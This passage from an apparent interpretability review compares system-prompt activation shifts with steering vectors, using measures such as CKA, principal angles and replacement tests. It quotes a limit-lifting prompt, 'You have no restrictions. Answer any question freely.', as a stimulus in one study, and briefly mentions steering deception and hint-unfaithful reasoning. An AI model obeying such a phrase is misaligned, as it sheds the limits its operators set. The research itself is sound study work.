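The same behaviour can have several steering directions. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual samples, and some were nearly perpendicular to each other. A prompt shift could have a modest cosine with each of these vectors and still lie mostly in the space they span. A shift can also vary with the input, which is why Heyman and Vandeputte estimate a separate steering strength for each token. Some prompts even move the activations for different inputs in different directions. To answer "How many people are in this image?", a model may have to move the activations for photographs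 of two people one way and those for photographs of five people another, and the mean shift describes little of that change.

### How much of a steering vector lies along the main shift directions

Let $b_1, \dots, b_k$ be the first $k$ directions from the singular value decomposition of the shifts. The share of a steering vector's squared length that lies in the space they span is

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}(v\cdot b_j)^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

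In the invented sycophancy example, suppose the first direction points along the mean shift and has a cosine of 0.45 with the steering vector $v$, and the next two have cosines of 0.40 and 0.30. Then $C_1$ is 20% and $C_3$ is 45%. The highest cosine that any combination of the three directions can have with $v$ is the square root of $C_3$, or 0.67.

On average, a random vector with $d$ entries has $k/d$ of its squared length in the first $k$ directions. With $k$ = 10 and $d$ = 4,096, that is 0.24%. But vectors from a real model favor some directions over others, and the chance level rises with this anisotropy. If the first ten directions hold 60% of the shifts' squared length, a random vector with the same covariance as the shifts will have about 60% of its squared length there too. The captured share also rises with $k$ for any vector, reaching 100% when $k = d$, so it is best to plot the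 share against $k$ next to the covariance-matched chance level.

A high share doesn't mean that the prompt moves hidden states along $v$. If $v$ points along $b_{10}$, then $C_{10}$ is 100%, even if the prompt hardly uses that direction. To check, we can weight each direction by its share $p_j$ of the shifts' squared length:

$$\sum_j p_j \cos^2(v, b_j)$$

If $b_{10}$ holds 1% of the squared length, this gives 1%.

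The best combination of several steering vectors accounts for a fraction $\lVert Q^\top s\rVert^2 / \lVert s\rVert^2$ of the squared length of a shift $s$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the steering vectors. For example, the shift (3, 4, 5) has cosines of 0.42 and 0.57 with steering vectors along the first two axes, which account for 18% and 32% of its squared length, or half in total. Squared cosines can be added like this only when the steering vectors are perpendicular. If two of them are nearly parallel, adding their squared cosines counts the same agreement twice.

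### Principal angles

Principal angles compare two whole subspaces. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. To compute them, we choose perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span each subspace, put them in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and take the singular values of

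$$Q_A^\top Q_B$$

These are the cosines of the angles. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for canonical correlations, but the columns of its matrices describe patterns across inputs instead of directions among hidden states.

Suppose the prompt's shifts span the plane of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), while two steering vectors are (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The matrix of dot products between the two pairs has 0.8 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 37° and 90°. One direction in the prompt's plane roughly matches one in the steering plane, and the remaining direction in each plane is orthogonal to the other.

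The smallest angle is tempting to report, but it can only shrink as we add directions, because there are more pairs to choose from. For two random subspaces of the same dimension $k$, the largest cosine is about $2\sqrt{(k/d)(1-k/d)}$ when $k$ is large. With 4,096 entries, that gives roughly the following values:

| Dimension of each subspace | Largest cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 85° |
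| 100 | 0.30 | 72° |
| 400 | 0.59 | 54° |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 31° |
| 2,048 | almost 1 | almost 0° |

In a real model, even with few directions, the smallest angle can be close to 0° if both subspaces contain the component that unrelated prompts share, because that component alone is enough to make it small. We should therefore report all the angles, or the average of their squared cosines, which is 0.32 in the four-dimensional example and $k/d$ for random subspaces.

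### What CKA and Procrustes ignore

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't compare directions at all. It compares how a set of inputs is arranged. We stack the hidden states of $n$ tokens or texts as the rows of a matrix, $X$ without the prompt and $Y$ with it, and subtract the mean of each column to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^\top \tilde X\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde Y\rVert_F}$$

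where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is also a cosine, but between two tables that list the inner product of every pair of inputs. It runs from 0 to 1.

Procrustes comparison finds the rotation or reflection, usually with a change of scale, that brings $\tilde X$ as close as possible to $\tilde Y$. If the singular value decomposition of $\tilde X^\top \tilde Y$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the best rotation or reflection is $UV^\top$. The remaining error measures how much the arrangement has changed shape.

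Take four hidden states at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and suppose a prompt changes them in one of these ways:

| Change | Length of mean shift | CKA | Relative Procrustes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (3, 4) to all of them | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotate them by 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Double them | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stretch the second entry fourfold | 0 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The first row holds in general. Adding $\alpha v$ to every hidden state shifts the column means by exactly $\alpha v$, and centring subtracts it, so $\tilde Y = \tilde X$ and CKA is 1 whatever the vector's length. **CKA therefore can't detect constant steering at the layer where we steer.** In later layers it may fall below 1, because the model can process the shifted states differently.

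Ignoring translations and rotations makes sense for Kornblith and colleagues, who wanted to compare networks trained separately. The seventeenth entry of one network's hidden state has no relation to the seventeenth entry of another's. We compare a model with itself at the same layer, where a translation or rotation can affect what later layers compute.

CKA has other weaknesses that matter here. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that ordinary CKA can be high for unrelated data when there are many more entries than inputs. For two unrelated random sets of $n$ states with $d$ entries, the approximation they cite reduces to

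$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

With 4,096 entries, the CKA of unrelated sets is 0.995 for 20 tokens and still 0.95 for 200. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so their effective dimension roughly takes the place of $d$. If it is 40, unrelated sets of 20 tokens would have a CKA of about 0.66. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which stays near 0 for unrelated data, and a control that shuffles the inputs. When they shuffled brain recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures people had seen, ordinary CKA between the recordings and two image networks hardly changed.

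CKA also depends on which tokens move. If we steer only the answer but compute CKA over the question and answer together, CKA can fall because one group has moved relative to the other. A token with a massive activation in both runs can instead dominate both tables and keep CKA near 1, even if the prompt rearranges all the other tokens. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures that use only the order of similarities, and shows that the proportion of outliers limits their influence on these measures. With ordinary CKA, leaving out tokens with massive activations is safer.

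Switching to canonical correlations doesn't help, because they are unchanged by any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this property can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as inputs. This is likely to be a problem with 4,096-dimensional activations, since most studies of prompts use far fewer inputs than that.

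### Layer coverage in 17 models

Usama and Chang based their main results on CKA. They computed it over the tokens of each question, averaged it over all questions, and counted a layer as altered if the average was below 0.95. The table shows the percentage of altered layers (layer coverage) for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of prompt | Example | Mean coverage | Standard deviation |
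|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A grumpy old man who hates technology | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Format | Answer only in bullet points | 44.5% | 14.2 |
| Domain | A doctor who specialises in cardiology | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | Refuse requests related to violence or hacking | 7.3% | 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% | 9.7 |

Larger models also had a gap between persona and safety prompts. Coverage was 81.5% for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts in Llama-3.1-70B, and 33.0% and 5.1% in Qwen2.5-72B. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since the safety prompts were slightly longer. Averaged over all 20 prompts, coverage ranged from 3.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. The percentages depend heavily on the threshold, but the ranking of models hardly changes between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99.

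To justify the 0.95 threshold, Usama and Chang measured CKA under identical prompts and got 0.997 ± 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below this value, but their figures give (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003, or about 16. That is still more than enough to rule out measurement noise, though not effects that any system prompt would have. The minimal prompts are the better baseline for those effects, and safety prompts did not have significantly higher coverage than minimal ones.

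The researchers then tested whether the altered layers affect what the model writes. They ran each model under a prompt and replaced the activations at either the five layers with the lowest CKA or the five with the highest, using activations from the run without a prompt. On ten programming questions, they measured how much each replacement changed the proportion of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the low-CKA layers had the larger effect, by a margin of more than 0.01. In the three largest models, it changed the proportion by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

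This is good evidence that CKA finds layers where a prompt affects the format of an answer. It doesn't show that the rearrangement measured by CKA causes the effect, because the replacement removes the prompt's whole shift, including any part that is the same for every token. That part is probably also larger in layers with low CKA. An experiment on programming questions also can't show whether safety prompts work through the same layers.

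Low coverage doesn't rule out a shift along a steering vector, because CKA is unaffected by any movement that all tokens share. CKA also barely responds to small rearrangements. It is at its maximum of 1 when nothing changes, so its distance from 1 grows with the square of a small change.

Another possible explanation is the choice of questions. The 100 questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and creative writing, where a safety instruction calls for little change in the model's behavior. Coverage might be higher for requests that the model should refuse.

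Usama and Chang also found that restrictive safety prompts and the prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." had almost the same CKA profile across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. They conclude that both kinds of prompt use identical computational pathways. But CKA has no sign, so the profiles could match even if one kind moved hidden states towards refusal and the other away from it. Projecting both shifts onto a refusal vector would show whether they move in the same direction along it.

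Two further correlations in the study support this reading of CKA. CKA agreed almost perfectly with Procrustes distance (0.99), but this is weak confirmation because both measures ignore the same changes. Its correlation with cosine similarity was only 0.03, so layer coverage can't be converted into a cosine. Usama and Chang predict that steering in early layers would produce more coverage than any system prompt, but they haven't tested this. If the steering adds one constant vector to all tokens, any coverage must come from how later layers process it.

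### How simple a map can turn one prompt into another

CKA ignores translation, rotation and scale. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how much each of these changes contributes. They took pairs of prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and ran both on the same inputs. One of their six datasets has 1,920 short stories that combine eight topics with eight emotions. They recorded the hidden state at the last input token and looked for a single map that turns the states under one prompt into those under the other.

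They fitted five kinds of map, each of which includes the one before it as a special case:

| Map | Formula for a hidden state $x$ | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + b$ | The same shift for every input |
| Rigid | $b + c\,(x-a)\,Q$ | Rotation or reflection, and one change of scale |
| Axis-scaled | $b + (x-a)\,Q D$ | A separate scale for each rotated axis |
| Affine | $b + (x-a)\,M$ | Any linear mixing of entries |
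| Nonlinear | $b + g(x-a)$ | A small neural network $g$ |

To compare them, the researchers fitted each map $f$ on four fifths of the inputs and tested it on the rest:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert X^B - f(X^A)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^B - X^A\rVert_F^2}$$

The fraction is the squared relative error over all test inputs, so an $R^2$ of 0.75 means a relative error of 0.5. Each map's contribution is the increase in $R^2$ over the simpler map before it.

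The models were OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and three models that also accept images. The difference between prompts grew with depth, from 1–10% of the hidden states' length in early layers to 30–100% in the last ones. On average, translation explained the largest share of this difference. The step to affine maps added the next largest share, followed by rigid maps, and axis scaling and the nonlinear network added the least. This order was the same for all six kinds of prompt pair. Translation dominated in early layers, and the other maps contributed more in middle and late layers, especially the last ones.

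OPT-2.7B depended less on translation in early layers than Llama and Qwen did. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that the models encode instructions differently. Training and prompt format may also matter. OPT is a base model and received its input in a plain question-and-answer format, whereas Llama and Qwen were trained to follow instructions and used a chat template.

The maps carried over fairly well to new wordings. In Llama, maps fitted to paraphrases of the emotion question worked almost as well for the original question, except in the earliest layers. They carried over less well to new texts. When the researchers fitted maps on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less in deep layers. Maps fitted on those passages and applied to the stories worked better.

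### Replacing a hidden state by its mapped version

In the replacement test, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model under prompt A, replaced the last input token's hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted the real hidden state from prompt B.

They scored the mapped states by whether inputs with the same correct answer to prompt B lay close together. Affine maps were the simplest to come close to the arrangement under prompt B, and the nonlinear network added a smaller improvement. Translation and rigid maps don't change the relative distances between inputs, so they couldn't have improved these scores even if they had matched the mean shift perfectly. The scores could therefore only be used to test whether affine maps did better than axis-scaled ones.

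Comparing the models' answers is fairer, because any of the maps could change them. Translation alone moved many answers towards those for prompt B, and each more flexible map brought them closer. One example tested the change from "Are there people in this image?" to "How many people are in this image?" at layer 22 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using seven photographs. With the real hidden state from prompt B, the model gave a count for every photograph. Translation produced the same count for four of them, the rigid map for six and the affine map for all seven.

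Translation did worse when prompt A had nothing to do with the image. Starting from "What is 2+2?", it produced "two" for six of the seven photographs, including ones where the real hidden state produced "0" or "five". The rigid map got those right. Because that map is the same for every photograph, the hidden state must already have contained information about the number of people, but adding a constant vector wasn't enough to make the model use it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, translation failed even when prompt A asked whether there were people. The model still answered yes in all five published examples, while the affine map produced counts. These are only a few examples, but they show that the same kind of intervention can be enough in one model and not in another.

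### What this implies for a single steering vector

The translation in this study is the mean prompt shift, so it is the constant vector with the lowest squared error on the fitted inputs. A steering vector from other material can't beat it on those inputs. If its cosine with the mean shift is $\cos(\bar s, v)$, the best it can do at any fixed strength is

$$R^2_{v} = \cos^2(\bar s, v)\; R^2_{\text{translation}}$$

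In the sycophancy example, the mean shift accounts for 25% of the shifts' squared length, while a steering vector that has a cosine of 0.45 with the mean accounts for only 5%.

Translation comes first, which is encouraging for steering and may partly explain why adding a constant vector works at all. But this result is for maps between two questions, at a single token. A persona prompt may shift hidden states more uniformly than a question that makes the model sort inputs by emotion, or its effect may depend more on what the user says. The high layer coverage of persona prompts suggests at least some rearrangement.

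More flexible steering requires estimating more parameters. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, a translation has 4,096 parameters at each layer, while an affine map has about 16.8 million. I would fit the translation first and use a more flexible map only if it lowers the error on new inputs and improves the model's answers.

| Question | Measure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt's average effect point along a steering vector? | Cosine with the mean shift | Length, and differences between inputs |
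| Does the steering vector lie among the main shift directions? | Captured share $C_k$ | How much the prompt uses each direction |
| Could several steering vectors together reproduce a shift? | Share of the shift in the space they span | Whether one fixed combination suits every input |
| Do two sets of directions overlap? | All principal angles | The sign and size of movement along each direction |
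| Does the prompt rearrange inputs relative to each other? | Debiased CKA or Procrustes error | Constant shifts, rotations and uniform scaling |
| How simple a map can imitate the prompt? | $R^2$ on new inputs for each kind of map | Whether the model uses the part that the map explains |
| Does the mapped state change the answer? | Replacement test | Effects of the prompt at other tokens and layers |

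## What agreement in direction says about behaviour

Most of the measures so far compare hidden states with each other. From these comparisons, people tend to infer that a steering vector with a high cosine to the prompt shift will affect behaviour as the prompt does, and that a low cosine means the prompt and the vector work differently.

Neither follows from geometry alone, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. In the invented sycophancy example, the prompt shift has length 8, with a component of 3.6 along the steering vector and 7.1 perpendicular to it. If later layers ignore the perpendicular component, adding a vector of length 3.6 along the steering vector has the same effect as the whole shift, although the cosine is only 0.45. If they respond only to the perpendicular component, the steering vector has no effect. Even a cosine of 0.95 would leave a perpendicular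 component of length 2.5, and later layers could be responding to that component.

### High cosines without the effect

The role vectors of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues are a good test of whether a high cosine guarantees an effect on behaviour. They come from the role prompts' own activations, so they should have high cosines with the shifts those prompts cause, though they also include the effect of different words. The vectors were about equally stable in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so they should have worked in both if direction were enough.

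In Qwen, the rise in success from 9.3% to 32.0% mentioned earlier came at temperature 1, its best setting. The role prompt reached about 35% at that temperature, and it led steering by 10.9 percentage points at temperature 0 and 8.5 at temperature 0.5. In Llama, steering helped only at temperature 0, and the prompt led by 19 to 20 points at every temperature. The table shows each model's best setting.

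| Measure | Qwen, temperature 1 | Llama, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in success from the role vector | +22.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Change in success from a random direction of the same length | +2.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Rise on the role's own criteria, minus the average rise on the other five roles' | 24.7 points | 9.0 points |
| Judge picks the intended role, unsteered | 17.0% | 17.2% |
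| Judge picks the intended role, steered | 36.9% | 26.5% |
| Judge picks the intended role, prompted | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Neither random-direction result is distinguishable from zero, and a judge guessing among six roles would be right 16.7% of the time. The controls show that the vectors make the models express the intended role, not just write more distinctively. They also show how far Llama's vectors fall short of the prompt, although part of that gap may arise because Llama names its role outright in about a quarter of its prompted answers.

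Even in Qwen, similar success rates don't mean similar hidden states. The chosen steering strength was 0.3 times the length of a typical hidden state, while the role vectors were originally about 0.1 times that length. Steering therefore moved the hidden state about three times as far as the prompt's mean shift. If the directions match, the steered state is off from the mean prompted state by about twice the length of that shift, a relative error of about 2.

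Why Llama barely responds is unclear. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tried 103 combinations of layer and strength in Llama, and none raised the average role score above the unsteered model's. In Qwen, 37 of 70 combinations did, so their strict definition of success can't be the whole explanation. They also built a vector for answering in French, which made Qwen write coherent French but failed in Llama at every strength. They conclude that their code works and that the problem isn't specific to roles. The French vector does show that the code works for Qwen, but a fault affecting only Llama could also make both kinds of vector fail.

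They suggest several changes that might help, including steering at other layers, using lower strengths, contrasting encouraging prompts with discouraging ones, and steering the prompt's tokens as well. They steered only generated tokens, from the second onward. A different setup might well succeed, since Chen and colleagues steered the same Llama model with contrasting prompts and scored it on a continuous scale.

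Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also steered Llama-3.1-8B with vectors from contrasting prompts and found that how well steering works depends on the behaviour. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed each of 50 behaviours, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
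| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Steering too strongly may explain part of the gap, because coherence averaged only 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Either way, a vector extracted from prompts for a behaviour won't necessarily have the same effect as such prompts.

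### Low cosines with similar effects

Braun and colleagues tested whether vectors with different directions can have similar effects. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour of AI assistants. For each set, they built vectors at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat from the same 250 questions in seven formats. The formats combined up to three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction and five worked examples. They then steered the model on 500 other questions, all in one plain format, and measured how much its preference for the target answer changed.

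Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet the vectors from every format strengthened the target behaviour on average, and no format was clearly best. A behaviour that was easy to steer with vectors from one format was usually easy to steer with vectors from another. Sampling noise can't explain the low cosines, since vectors from 200 or more examples in one format were nearly identical.

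This is strong evidence that a low cosine doesn't imply a different average effect. But two vectors with equal average effects could still help on different questions, because about a third of the answers moved in the wrong direction (3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour). Correlating the vectors' effects question by question would show whether they do.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports apparent counterexamples to both inferences. In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned a misleading hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 10 points on the reasoning tasks of BBH. A vector from one set of questions worked about as well on another set as that set's own vector did. This was true even of the BBH vector, although its direction was not similar to the others. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors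 from different sets were moderately aligned, but steering had little effect overall.

How well a vector transfers seems to depend on the questions being answered. Across the three models, a vector's effect on a new set of questions correlated at 0.97 with the effect of that set's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original set. Shared test questions inflate the 0.97, but the pattern held in a control that separated them.

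I put less weight on the BBH vector than on the results of Braun and colleagues. Its low cosines may only reflect its early layer, since vectors at different layers can look unrelated and still lead to similar outputs. The study's list of experiments also doesn't include steering with a random vector. If the effect depends mainly on the test questions, we need to know whether any disturbance of that size would have made Gemma mention the hint more often.

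### Why many vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general explanation. For weak steering, the change in the model's scores for the next token is approximately

$$o(h + \alpha v) - o(h) \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each score changes with each entry of the hidden state. If a vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, adding any multiple of it to $v$ makes no difference:

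$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv$$

If even one direction has no effect on a model's answer, infinitely many vectors have the same predicted effect. Suppose the answer depends only on the first of two entries. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) then have identical effects, although their cosine is −0.6. We can't tell from the model's answers which of them it "really" uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath make three explicit assumptions. The layers after the steering must be smooth enough for the linear approximation, different levels of a trait must produce distinguishable hidden states, and steering must be able to affect the output. The proof also requires a direction that $J$ maps to zero, which these assumptions don't guarantee. $J$ has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the hidden state. Because there are far more rows than columns, $J$ may not map any nonzero direction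 exactly to zero. $J$ also changes with the hidden state, so the same $v_0$ would have to work for the $J$ of every text. And $J$ describes only the effect on the next token, while steering one token can also affect later tokens through attention.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the ignored directions are numerous in practice, and estimate that hidden states have an effective rank of only 57 in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. But these estimates come from how hidden states vary over 200 prompts, not from $J$. Pushing the model along a direction in which hidden states rarely vary may still have a large effect. With one hidden state per prompt, the rank also couldn't exceed 200 in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't checked whether the ignored directions are the same as those in which hidden states rarely vary.

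Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on five traits, such as formality and politeness. They steered with a difference in means $v$ and then with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector, and compared classifier scores for the answers. The differences averaged about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which by convention are negligible. However, the random vectors had length 1, so adding them hardly changed $v$ if $v$ was much longer. In a later test, the differences reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

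Another test compared $v$ with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the answers differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but their answers differed by only 0.19. The comparison doesn't include unsteered answers, though, so the answers could be similar because neither vector had much effect.

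The next-token scores give a less favourable picture. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how much these scores change when a random perpendicular vector is added to $v$, and divided this by the change when a random vector of the same length replaces $v$. They take ratios below 1 as evidence of equivalence, and found values from 0.47 to 0.73. But in the linear approximation, the ratio is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

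where $k$ is the effect of $v$ on the scores divided by the effect of a random vector of the same length. A model that responded equally to every direction would have a ratio of 0.71. The reported values correspond to a $k$ of roughly 0.9 to 1.9, so random vectors changed the scores at least half as much as $v$ did. They may have left the measured trait alone, but the model did not ignore them.

The experiments therefore don't establish that most directions have no effect on later layers. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because two vectors can have nearly the same effect on a trait if they differ only in directions that hardly influence it. That would explain why the seven prompt formats had similar effects. It would also fit the sycophancy vectors of Heyman and Vandeputte, which had low cosines with each other but brought Llama-3.2-3B close to the same prompted states.

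### What geometry does predict

Cosines can still indicate how well steering works. Braun and colleagues computed the difference between the two answers' activations for each training question, then averaged the cosines between these differences and the steering vector. Behaviours with higher average cosines were easier to steer, and steering moved fewer of their answers the wrong way.

A second predictor was how well the vector separates the two groups of examples. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures this with the discriminability index

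$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the mean projections of the positive and negative examples, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. In the sycophancy example, the means are 10 apart. If both groups have a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 12 it is 0.83, and they overlap heavily.

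Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steered trait scores was −0.045. The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| | Braun and colleagues and the thesis | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 |
| Task | 36 behaviours, two fixed answers | 50 behaviours, free answers |
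| Geometric measure | Agreement among differences, and separation relative to spread | Size of the gap between positive and negative examples |
| Measure of steering | Change in preference compared with no steering | Trait score of the steered answers |

Bas and Novak treat a gap of 10 the same whether the standard deviation is 2 or 12. They describe this measure once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it may not be geometric. They measure steering by the level of a trait rather than the change in it, so a trait that the model already shows, such as agreeableness, can score high even if the vector has no effect. With 50 behaviours, a correlation of −0.045 has a 95% interval of about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

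The larger effect at higher agreement may come partly from longer steering vectors. If all the training differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector equals the vector's length divided by theirs, so higher agreement produces a longer vector. Braun and colleagues ran most of their experiments without rescaling the vectors. This is less of a concern for the share of answers that moved the wrong way, because a longer vector doesn't by itself turn a harmful effect into a helpful one.

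These measures can help predict whether a steering vector will work at all. We can't use them to predict whether it will have the same effect as a particular prompt, because neither study compared its vectors with the shift that a separate prompt causes.

### Three tests that go beyond the cosine

To find out whether a prompt works through the steering direction, we have to change the hidden states and observe the answers. In the sycophancy example, with mean prompt shift $\bar s$ and steering vector $v$, we would do this on questions that weren't used to measure either.

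1. **Add the prompt shift without the prompt.** Add $\bar s$, at its full length of 8, to the hidden states at the chosen layer. If the model becomes flattering, a constant vector at this layer is enough to produce the effect. If it doesn't, the prompt may depend on other layers or on shifts that vary between tokens, and even a cosine of 1 with $\bar s$ wouldn't make $v$ a replacement. The role vectors of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues come close to this test, except that they include the effect of different words and the researchers rescaled them.

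2. **Remove the steering direction from the prompted run.** Keep the prompt, but undo the movement along $v$. If the projection is 31.0 without the prompt and 34.6 with it, set it back to 31.0. Setting it to 0 would also remove what the text itself contributes, and could damage the answer for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In practice, this means running the model on the same growing text without the prompt to obtain the 31.0 at each token. Later layers can still read the prompt and restore the movement, so the test should be repeated with the removal at every later layer, using that layer's own vector. If the flattery disappears, the prompt needs the movement along $v$.

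3. **Add only the part of the shift outside the steering direction.** Without the prompt, add the perpendicular part of $\bar s$, which has length 7.1. If this makes the model flattering, the prompt has a way of producing flattery that doesn't involve $v$ at this layer. Steering Qwen with only the role-specific part of a role vector was a similar experiment, but it split the vector differently.

Each test needs a control that adds a random vector of the same length as the one being tested: 8 for the whole shift, 3.6 for the removal and 7.1 for the perpendicular part. The minimum control is a vector with a uniformly random direction. A stricter control draws the direction using the covariance of real prompt shifts, because the model may be more sensitive to directions in which its hidden states normally vary. If a random vector has the same effect as the tested one, the effect reflects the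 size of the change rather than its direction.

It is also useful to steer with $v$ alone, at lengths 3.6 and 7.1. Steering at 3.6 tests whether the prompt's own movement along $v$ is sufficient, and steering at 7.1 allows a comparison with the perpendicular part at equal length.

| Whole shift added | Movement along $v$ removed from the prompted run | Perpendicular part added | Most likely explanation |
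|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery appears | Flattery disappears | No effect | The prompt needs $v$, even if the cosine is low |
| Flattery appears | Flattery remains | Flattery appears | The prompt works outside $v$, even if the cosine is high |
| Flattery appears | Flattery weakens | Some flattery appears | Both parts contribute |
| Flattery appears | Flattery remains | No effect | Movement along $v$ is one way to produce flattery, but the prompt has another, at other tokens or layers |
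| No effect | Flattery disappears | No effect | The movement along $v$ is necessary, but a constant shift at this layer is not enough |

In the first row, $v$ at length 3.6 should produce flattery by itself. If it doesn't, the prompt needs both parts together.

Most real results will be partial, so the tests need many answers. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used 540 pairs of answers in each setting, and their 95% interval for the 22.8-point gain in Qwen still extended about 4 points either way. A judge should score coherence separately, because the flattery would also disappear if the removal made the model incoherent.
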